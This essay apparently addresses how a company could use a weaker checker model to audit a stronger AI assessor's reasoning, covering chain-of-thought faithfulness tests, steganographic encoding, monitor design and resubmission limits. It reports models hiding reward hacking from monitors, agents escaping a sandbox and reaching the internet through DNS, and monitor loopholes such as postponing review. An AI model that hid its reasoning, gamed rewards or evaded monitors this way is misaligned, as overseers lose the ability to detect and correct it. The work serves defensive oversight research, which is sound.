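An *ε* of 0.02, for example, means the reader's accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the ideal reader's. Even the ideal reader gains nothing from a chain that adds no information about the behaviour.

A weaker checker is likely to have a wider information gap and make more elicitation errors. It may not follow a compressed remark in the assessor's working, which widens the information gap. It may also understand the remark but not realise that it describes a serious fault, which is an elicitation error. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have limited ability to encode their reasoning. If that ability grows, the information gap could become the larger problem.

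The assessor has no information gap when it reads its own chains of thought, and it can predict its own outputs from them. A company that distrusts the assessor can't rely on those predictions. A closely related model may have part of the same advantage, but it is also more likely to share the assessor's mistakes.

### Changing a step, or forbidding written steps

A simple way to test whether the assessor made up its reasons after reaching an answer is to change one step in its written reasoning on a problem with a known answer, then have it continue from there. If the final answer changes accordingly, the assessor was relying on what it had written. If the answer stays the same, the assessor may have reached it without using the written reasoning.

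*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) applies this test to models of up to 14 billion parameters, on problems that require a known number of steps. None of the models could solve problems of four or more steps internally. On those problems, the larger models followed the altered steps more consistently than the smaller ones and almost never silently repaired them. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that larger models often depend less on their chains of thought. The newer paper attributes the difference to task difficulty. When a task is easy for a model, the chain is redundant, and the model may answer correctly whatever the chain contains.

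On ordinary maths problems, an assessor that ignores an altered step may have recalculated the figure from the question. The company therefore has to run the test on problems that the assessor can't solve without writing out its reasoning. To find them, people can first forbid the assessor to write any reasoning and rule out the problems it still gets right.

That preliminary test also gives a rough idea of how much the assessor could do without writing down its reasoning. It would probably need to write out a lot of reasoning to hide a fault inside a long statistical argument, but it might be able to decide to be lenient, or leave five bad runs out of a list, without writing any.

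### Paraphrasing the chain

If a chain contains a code that depends on particular wording, rewriting the chain should destroy the code. The test has four steps:

1. The assessor solves problems with known answers, and people keep its chains of thought without the answers.
2. Another model rewrites each chain in different words, with instructions to preserve the content.
3. The assessor receives each problem with the rewritten chain and has to answer immediately.
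4. People compare its accuracy with its accuracy when it receives the original chains.

A drop in accuracy suggests something in the wording mattered. It could also mean the rewriting damaged ordinary reasoning, so people need to check a sample of the rewritten chains against the originals.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes codes. They trained models to pass on one decisive fact through loan summaries, using six simple codes, and to decide on the loan from the summary. Before any paraphrasing, all the decisions were right. After mild paraphrasing based on an existing prompt, models using five of the six codes were still right in 84% to 100% of cases. More aggressive paraphrasing seriously damaged four codes, but models using the other two were still right in 95% and 100% of cases.

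Those two codes survived paraphrasing because they were in the meaning of the summaries. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning and therefore the code, so better paraphrasing can't solve this problem.

The aggressive rewrite also altered relevant content in 16% of the summaries. One rewrite turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold error. The researchers tested a reader on 2,000 summaries that contained no code. It correctly rejected 67% of the bad applications before the aggressive rewrite and 59% after it. A company that saw a similar drop in its assessor's performance could wrongly suspect that the summaries contained a code.

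### Paraphrase and distil

Roger, in a 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposed a version of the test that doesn't depend on the assessor's cooperation. It targets codes that a model may have learned during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers. The *base model*, the version from before that stage, shouldn't know any such code. The procedure is to:

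1. collect chains of thought that led the trained model to correct answers, and have another model paraphrase them;
2. train one copy of the base model on the original chains and a second copy on the paraphrased ones;
3. compare the two copies on new problems.

If the original chains carry useful hidden information, the first copy can learn to use it and should do better. Anthropic used this procedure to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues described Anthropic as the only leading developer that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning. They also list several other possible explanations for each result.

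| Result | Explanation the test looks for | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two copies do equally well | The trained model didn't need a code | The paraphrase left the code intact, or the base model couldn't learn the code from the examples |
| The copy trained on the originals does better | The originals carried a useful code | The paraphrase removed real reasoning steps, or its text was harder to learn from |

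A company could reduce the ambiguity by first running the procedure on a copy of the model deliberately trained to use a known code. If the test misses that code, an equal result for the assessor is only weak evidence that the assessor doesn't use one. The procedure also requires the base model and the means to train it, so usually only the assessor's developer can run it.

### Comparing what two readers gain from a chain

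The decision-theoretic account by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues sets aside the question of whether the text looks suspicious. If a chain contains hidden information, a reader that can decode it should be able to do more with the chain than a reader that can't. The researchers therefore give both readers the same task, with and without the chain, and calculate for each

gain = best score with the chain − best score without it

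In the audit, the two readers would be the assessor, which wrote the chain, and the checker. The *steganographic gap* is then

gap = assessor's gain − checker's gain

Dividing the gap by the assessor's gain gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. If the chain raises the assessor's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the checker's from 30% to 45%, the gains are 50 and 15 points, the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 0.7. So the checker can't use 70% of what the assessor gets from the chain.

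Current models have only limited ability to encode their reasoning, so the researchers created artificial codes to test whether the measure would detect them. When a model trained to use a code wrote the chains and an untrained model read them, the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.29 when the reader had been trained on a smaller version of the code, and close to zero when the same model wrote and read the chains.

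These experiments are also among the few that vary the strength of the reader. Giving readers more time to reason about a chain narrowed the gap, and they more often worked out the code explicitly. But larger or newer readers weren't always better. On chains from a specially trained version of GPT-4.1, readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share patterns that help them decode each other's text, though stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the result. If shared patterns do help, a checker from another developer will be more independent of the assessor but worse at reading any code the assessor uses.

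With a weak checker, the measure can mislead in both directions. A positive gap may mean only that the checker didn't understand difficult but honest reasoning. The researchers recommend trying several checkers of different strengths, because a gap that persists with very capable checkers is better evidence of a code.

A code may also be present when the gap is zero or less. If the chain raises the assessor's accuracy from 80% to 90% and the checker's from 40% to 60%, the gap is −10 points, because the checker had more to gain from the readable part. Some of the assessor's 10-point gain could still come from a part that the checker can't read. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues observed negative gaps of this kind with a small reader when they encoded only a little of the text.

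The measure also depends on the task. A chain may hide nothing about the answer to a maths problem but still omit that the assessor knew it was in a test. The company has to choose tasks with known answers that match the kinds of hidden information it worries about. A hidden message that affects behaviour only months later won't show up. An assessor that recognised the test could also answer badly on purpose to shrink its own gain. To do this convincingly, it would have to match the checker's level, so the researchers suggest keeping the checker's identity secret or using several checkers.

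### How well can a model steer its own chain?

A model that can't control what it writes in its chain of thought would struggle to keep incriminating lines out of it. In March 2026, researchers from several universities and OpenAI released CoT-Control, a set of more than 14,000 tasks that measures this control. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought. For example, a model may have to solve a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its chain of thought. The score is the share of chains that follow the instruction.

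According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the 13 or so models scored below 10%, with scores ranging from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models followed such instructions in 38% to 69% of their final answers. GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but wrote it, noted the mistake, and then wrote it four more times. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper that introduced the tasks, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 5% on instructions like the one about chromosomes.

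Longer chains and harder problems lowered the scores, and reinforcement learning lowered them by more than a factor of ten. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored unusually high. A commenter discussing *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' own post about the work, guessed that Anthropic may have trained that model's chains directly, and that its later models may have had more reinforcement learning and no direct training on their chains.

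OpenAI called the low scores good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but six months later its results had changed. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI limited the comparison to this length because short chains are easier to control. The UK AI Security Institute found 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra in its own test, with much less control over long stretches of reasoning.

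Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the March study had found. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chains of thought and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture aren't responsible. The increase coincided with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing anything.

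A low score doesn't establish that a model's chains are honest, because CoT-Control measures whether a model can follow someone else's instruction about its chain, and a model with an aim of its own might behave differently. The March study also didn't test whether further training could raise the scores. A high score means the model has an ability it could misuse, so the company can no longer assume that an incriminating thought would appear in the chain.

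### Weaker models reading stronger ones

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) provides some of the best support for monitoring chains of thought. A weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning on programming tasks and could detect when the stronger model was cheating. But when training also penalised the stronger model for reasoning that the weaker model flagged, the stronger model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

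Anwar, Bakker and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small model, Qwen 7B, that they trained on hard maths problems. They deliberately set the marking to give full credit for any negative number. A monitor read the model's chain of thought for signs that it was exploiting this fault, and the researchers rewarded the model for good marks and for passing the monitor's check. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the fault. The researchers also found that concealment can arise without any pressure on the chain of thought.

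They then added another reward that was high when the model's answer was much more likely after the chain of thought it came with than after other chains the model had written for the same problem. This reduced both the cheating and the concealment. But it doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning, because an after-the-fact excuse can also make the answer easy to predict.

This is another reason not to use the checker's judgements, including those about the chain of thought, to train the assessor. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has committed not to directly train the chains of thought of its leading models.

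Astra's results suggest that this precaution may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, read Astra's chains of thought and answered questions such as whether a planted hint had influenced an answer or whether Astra had cheated on a task. OpenAI compared Sol's answers with known results, then repeated the test with Sol reading only Astra's actions and outputs, and again with Sol reading everything. When Sol read only the chains of thought, it detected less about Astra's behaviour than about its own at most chain lengths. It also generally detected less about Astra's when it read everything, but it detected more when it read only actions and outputs.

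Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty. When the chains were long, most of the difference disappeared, though not in the health questions about patients' opinions or in a test of destructive actions. Astra could also sometimes evade its monitors when told to. OpenAI still deployed it because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions in other tests.

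OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning. It had Astra do a software task while secretly solving a maths problem that needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that saw both the chain of thought and the actions detected the hidden maths every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide reasoning that a task requires. However, OpenAI told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, whereas the company's checker won't be told what kind of secret to look for.

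Few of these results show how detection changes with the strength of the reader. OpenAI's main comparison used a single monitor, only one generation behind Astra. A checker much weaker than Sol might miss more, but these figures aren't enough to calculate how much more. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the planted-influence test with several readers of increasing strength and see whether the detection rate is still rising at the checker's level.

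The reader also needs the original reasoning rather than a summary. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's public service sometimes supplied no summary of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may also drop the hesitations and changes of mind that a monitor needs. The original reasoning has become harder to read too. The institute could generally understand Astra's, but it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

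The next models may write down even less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which run text through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Several AI safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning is completely opaque (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

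### What a clean result permits the company to claim

If the company runs all these tests on its assessor and finds nothing wrong, it can report the result in a short statement proposed by Li and colleagues. The statement names the property claimed, the exact text the reader saw and each link between the model's computation and the reader's judgement. For each link, it records whether tests supported it, tests failed to support it or the claim assumes it. A claim is *licensed* if tests support every link it needs, and *conditionally licensed* if it assumes one or more of those links and tests support the rest. It isn't licensed if any link it needs failed its test.

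With made-up results, the company's statement might look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the assessor's computation to its chain | None | Assumed |
| From the chain to the verdict | On practice systems, the verdict followed when people altered important steps | Supported |
| From the chain and verdict to the checker's finding | The checker flagged 59 of 60 planted influences, with few false alarms | Supported |

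The company may then claim that this checker, when reading original chains, detects influences like the planted ones. With one miss in 60, the upper limit on the checker's miss rate is about 8%. The company may make only a conditional claim that the chain describes how the assessor reached its verdict. If the assessor can also reach sound verdicts on practice systems without writing any reasoning, the company has a specific reason to doubt that claim and shouldn't present the chain as the assessor's real reasons.

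The other tests support similarly narrow claims. If paraphrasing doesn't lower the assessor's accuracy, the company may say that the assessor didn't depend on wording that this paraphraser changes. If there is no steganographic gap, the company may say that the assessor gained no more from its chains than the chosen readers did on the chosen tasks. None of these results justifies saying that the assessor has no hidden reasons.

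Each claim also applies only to the version of the assessor that the company tested, so the company has to run the tests again on any replacement before making the same claims.

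## Running the check and deciding what a pass is worth

The company now has a sorted report, a checker tested on planted flaws, an opponent and some results on the assessor's chain of thought. It still has to turn findings on 450 steps into one answer, and it should choose the rule for doing this before anyone sees the report. If the safety team chooses the rule afterwards, with a launch date approaching, it can nearly always find a reason why the rejected steps didn't matter.

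The simplest rule would be that the report passes if the checker accepts every step. But a checker with a false alarm rate of only 1% would accept all 450 steps of a perfectly sound report about once in 90 attempts. People therefore have to be able to overrule a rejection, and a pass is the joint work of the checker and the people who review its rejections. A workable rule might be:

- The report passes if the checker accepts each of the 450 steps or a named reviewer overrules the rejection in writing, and if people accept all 50 open steps.
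- A rejection that nobody has resolved by the deadline counts against the report.
- If people find a flaw in a step that the checker accepted, the report fails.
- The company may resubmit a failed report once, with a written account of what changed.
- Changing the checker, its instructions or the sorting of the steps counts as a resubmission.

### OpenAI's monitoring as a working comparison

OpenAI uses a system with similar parts to monitor its own AI agents. It expanded the system after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, when agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October,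 describes four layers of automated review and a human response.

| Layer | What it does at OpenAI | Nearest counterpart in the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in an agent's internal activity | None, since the checker reads all 450 steps |
| 1: reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | A copy of the checker reading one step and its evidence |
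| 2: investigating agent | Reads the agent's whole history and runs code in a sandbox | A copy of the checker with access to all the test logs |
| 3: automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records | Programs that compare the report with data the assessor couldn't alter |
| Human responders | Examine the evidence and contain the incident | Reviewers who settle rejections |

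The early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes false alarms. Because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic they didn't flag. OpenAI sends training runs for its most advanced models and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer model, as NDTV Profit reports.

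The most urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the behaviour it had recorded in the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent group has published a validation of this result. OpenAI also built the expanded system after studying the incident, so the replay resembles testing a checker on a flaw its designers have already seen.

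A real case from September is better evidence, because the designers couldn't have known about it in advance. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But one success can't establish a detection rate, since the monitors may have missed other breaches that nobody knows about.

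OpenAI's monitors review what agents do, not arguments that a system is safe. If a monitor suspects that an agent has left its sandbox, an investigator can check the network logs for the connection, but logs can't show whether forty tests cover the ways a model could do serious harm. A month before it described the monitors, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express.

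It is also unclear whether the reviewers are weaker than the models they read. According to Diario TI, monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those running on the related models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. Diario TI adds that OpenAI published no detection rates. If Sol also reviews Astra, the reviewer is the weaker model, but neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit names Astra's reviewer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) observes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. OpenAI's system is therefore a useful guide to organising a check, but it isn't evidence that a weaker model can audit a stronger one's reasons.

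### Keeping the assessor away from the controls

A check can fail because it never reads part of the material. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company between 21 July and 11 August. They examined the version in use up to 21 July, before most of the expansion, and Diario TI lists three of their findings:

- About 10% of the Codex traffic that the monitors should have read may have gone unread between May and July, because the system didn't review the points at which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space.
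- The monitor started only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could postpone the review indefinitely by continuing to act.
- Two settings that the monitored side could change switched off the monitoring of new agents.

One exploit could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

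The second and third faults gave the party under review some control over whether and when the review happened. An assessor could gain similar control by placing a claim in an unsorted appendix, or by citing a file it can change after the checker has read it. The company should therefore decide when a report is final and copy all the evidence at that moment. A program can then confirm that the checker received 450 steps and returned 450 findings.

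The report, the evidence, the checker's exact instructions and every finding belong in storage that the assessor can't write to. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend similar protection for agents' transcripts, such as storage that accepts a record once and then blocks changes. The company should keep failed and abandoned submissions too, because a pass means much less if the same report failed the day before.

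### What people still read

Every rejected step goes to a person, along with the evidence and the checker's reason for rejecting it. A random sample of accepted steps also goes to people, because otherwise no one would see the flawed steps that the checker accepted. OpenAI sends its 5% sample to another model, but the company should send its own sample to people, since a second model may miss the same flaws as the checker. The reviewers should judge each step before they learn what the checker decided, or they may read the accepted steps less carefully.

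This takes more time than the safety team has, which is enough to read 100 steps. At a 10% false alarm rate, the team would have to read about 115, even with only one person reading each: about 45 false alarms, a 5% sample of the other 405 steps (about 20), and the 50 open steps. Halving the false alarm rate would bring the total down to about 94.

OpenAI has run into the same limit. Because of false alarms, it sends staff alerts around the clock only for the training of its most advanced models. It sends alerts for most other traffic during working hours and has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. Monitoring also uses computing power, and OpenAI estimated in August that it added 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

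A 5% sample of accepted steps is unlikely to catch the errors in any one report. If the checker has accepted three flawed steps, the sample has about a 14% chance of including at least one. Sampling is more informative over many audits. After ten reports, people will have read about 200 accepted steps. If all 200 were sound, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of accepted steps are flawed, which could still mean about six flawed steps in each report.

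### Who settles disagreements

The assessor may claim that the checker misread a table, or two reviewers may disagree about a step. The company can let the assessor reply once, in writing, and have a second reviewer judge the step without seeing the first one's decision. If the reviewers still disagree, the decision goes to someone the company named in advance who has nothing to gain from the launch. The rejection stands unless that person overrules it.

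OpenAI uses a similar default for serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In late October, it was still working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed the alert in time. An audit can allow days instead of minutes because the target system isn't in use yet.

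An outsider would be a more credible judge if they can report a disagreement publicly. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't disclose the redactions on their own authority. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. METR amended its public notice on 29 October, and OpenAI now says it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities and is still working on one fix.

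In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. For the company's audit, terms like Apollo's would at least let an outside reviewer say that they didn't accept a step, even if the evidence had to stay secret.

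The person who decides whether to deploy should also record which parts of the case they understand and which they accept because they trust the checker. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a *personal understanding statement* for this purpose. In it, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence that they can explain the case, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers devised tests of these abilities but haven't yet taken them.

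### Writing a claim that can fail

"A trusted model audited the reasons and found no serious problems" is a poor summary of a passed check, because almost no later discovery would contradict it. Even if the verdict turns out to be wrong, the company can still make the same statement.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues dealt with such a weak point in a trial of their method, in which a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. While developing the part of the safety case about overseeing the agent's code, the researchers withdrew a justification the case had inherited. They also raised three challenges about timing: the delay between detection and response, the growth of AI capabilities while the claim is in force, and faulty code in robots that customers already have.

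A company can replace an inherited assumption about oversight with a detection rate and the false alarm rate that goes with it. For the audit, the claim might be:

> The check rejects at least 70% of flawed justifications and at most 5% of sound ones. These rates apply to version 3 of the checker, with access to the original logs, and to the six kinds of flaw in the test set. The claim expires after six months, or earlier if the assessor or the checker changes.

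Besides the two rates, the claim needs to include a result that would refute it. Suppose the company tests the check on 60 new flawed justifications and promises to withdraw the claim if 25 or more of them pass. If the true pass rate is 30%, as claimed, the company has less than a 5% chance of withdrawing the claim by mistake. If the true rate is 50%, it has about a 92% chance of correctly withdrawing the claim.

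Besides a claim about detection, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose separate claims that monitors cover every place where a developer uses its models internally and that the monitors are trusted. In the audit, the count of steps supports the coverage claim, and the evidence the company gathered when it chose the checker supports the trust claim. If the company merged these into one claim about "effective oversight", a good detection rate could distract readers from a tenth of the report that no model had read.

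### The chance that a passed verdict is wrong

The chance that a passed verdict is wrong depends on how often the assessor is wrong in the first place, as well as on the check's detection rate. The company therefore can't estimate that chance from the detection rate alone, even if the rate has been well tested.

Suppose 10% of the assessor's verdicts are wrong, and the check passes 95% of sound justifications and 30% of flawed ones. These pass rates are made up. They apply to complete justifications and include any mistakes by the people who review rejections. For simplicity, suppose a verdict is wrong exactly when its justification is flawed. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 900 are right, and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are wrong, and 30 of those pass. So 30 of the 885 passed verdicts, or 3.4%, are wrong.

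In general, if *w* is the share of verdicts that are wrong, *m* the share of flawed justifications that pass and *s* the share of sound ones that pass, then

chance that a passed verdict is wrong = *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)*s*)

A pass multiplies the odds that a verdict is wrong by *m*/*s*, which is about 0.32 here, however reliable the assessor is. If half of the assessor's verdicts are wrong, one that passes still has a 24% chance of being wrong. If 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 0.3%.

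A failure is also informative, since 70 of the 115 verdicts that fail (61%) are wrong. The other 45 are right, so a company that treated every failure as proof of danger would often be mistaken.

| Situation | Flawed justifications that pass | Sound justifications that pass | Chance that a passed verdict is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| One check | 30% | 95% | 3.4% |
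| One check, with hidden reasoning | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Up to five independent tries | 83% | Over 99.9% | 8.5% |
| Two checkers with independent errors | 9% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Two checkers with identical errors | 30% | 95% | 3.4% |

In the third row, the assessor's real reasons are missing from everything the checker reads, and 80% of flawed justifications pass. The company can't tell from a pass whether the second or third row applies. If it gives the third row a 20% chance, flawed justifications pass 40% of the time on average, and a passed verdict has a 4.5% chance of being wrong.

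### Why resubmissions need a limit

If a flawed justification passes 30% of the time and the company can submit it five times, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, assuming each try is independent. Sound justifications gain little from more tries because nearly all of them pass the first time.

| Tries allowed | Chance that a passed verdict is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.4% |
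| 2 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 10 | 9.7% |

With enough tries, nearly everything passes and the figure returns to the original 10%.

These averages are for someone who knows only that the report eventually passed. Someone who also knows about earlier failures should be far more worried. A verdict that failed once and then passed, with nothing corrected in between, has a 33% chance of being wrong. If it failed four times before passing, it is almost certainly wrong, because a sound justification would hardly ever fail four times in a row. The company should report the number of tries alongside the result.

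Real tries aren't independent. If the checker always gives the same finding on the same text, resubmitting an unchanged report gains nothing. If the assessor learns from each rejection what the checker detects, its later tries are more dangerous than the table suggests. A report that corrects a real mistake should be checked again, but a person has to compare the two versions and confirm that the change removes the fault, because the assessor can also pass the check by rewording the step or deleting the sentence that exposed the problem.

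Some resubmissions are harder to recognise. A company might try several checkers and keep the one that accepted the report, or have the assessor write ten versions and submit the one that did best in a private trial. The limit has to cover every run of the check on the same target system, including trial runs.

OpenAI faces a related problem during training. When a model's behaviour triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, so that the model doesn't learn to hide such behaviour. An assessor that rewrites its report after each rejection also gets feedback from the check, even though nobody is training it. The company can reduce this feedback by showing the assessor the failed step and the evidence against it, but not the checker's full reasoning.

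### What a second checker adds

Suppose the company requires two checkers to pass the report, each with the same rates as before. If their errors are independent, a flawed justification passes both 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and a sound one about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The chance that a passed verdict is wrong drops from 3.4% to 1.1%, but almost 10% of sound justifications now fail, compared with 5% before.

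If the two checkers make identical errors, the second never changes the outcome, and the chance of error stays at 3.4%. If the second checker passes every flawed justification that the first passed but rejects different sound ones, fewer sound verdicts pass and the chance of error rises to about 3.6%.

Models often share mistakes, so the two checkers' errors are probably somewhere between independent and identical. To estimate the overlap, the company can run both checkers on the same flawed justifications and look only at those the first one passed. Suppose it uses 60, the first checker passes 18, and the second also passes 11 of those. If the two checkers' errors on sound justifications are independent, the chance that a passed verdict is wrong is about 2.2%. With only 18 cases, that chance could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.0%.

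The benefit also depends on requiring both passes. If the company accepts a report when *either* checker passes it, the second checker only gives a bad report another opportunity to pass, and the chance of error rises to 5.4% if the checkers' errors are independent.

### Which numbers are measurements and which are guesses

| Input | Value in the example | How the company could know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
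| Sound justifications that pass | 95% | By testing reports that experts have confirmed to be sound |
| Flawed justifications that pass | 30% | By planting flaws, but only for flaws like those in the test |
| Flawed justifications that pass because of hidden reasoning | 80% | A guess |
| Wrong verdicts before the check | 10% | Mostly a guess |
| Number of tries | 1 or 5 | From records that nobody can alter |
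| Overlap between two checkers' errors | None or complete | By testing both on the same flaws |

Even the measurable inputs are uncertain. If 18 of 60 flawed justifications pass in a test, the true pass rate for flawed justifications could plausibly be from 19% to 43%. The chance that a passed verdict is wrong then lies between about 2.2% and 4.8%, even if the other inputs are exactly right.

Behaviour in tests can also differ from behaviour in real use, in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. For the company, this suggests that tests may be more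 useful for choosing between two checkers than for finding the exact rate to use in the formula.

The figure for hidden reasoning has the weakest basis. The company can hide reasons it chooses in practice reports and count how many reports pass, but it can't know how often the assessor hides reasons or whether it does so in the same way. Both may also change with each new model. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising evaluations.

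The share of wrong verdicts is hard to estimate because wrong verdicts of "safe" can go unnoticed. The company could look at what happened after the assessor's earlier verdicts, but a system that has caused no harm in six months may still be unsafe. It could also test the assessor on practice systems with deliberately planted faults. That would measure how often the assessor misses those faults, but not how often real systems have faults of any kind.

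These guesses matter more if the company wants a very low chance of error. To cut the chance of error from 10% to 0.1%, it needs a check that passes fewer than 0.9% of flawed justifications. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test the checker on about 350 flawed justifications and have none pass. If the assessor is wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of error after a pass is about 0.4%, four times the target, and testing the checker would not reveal this.
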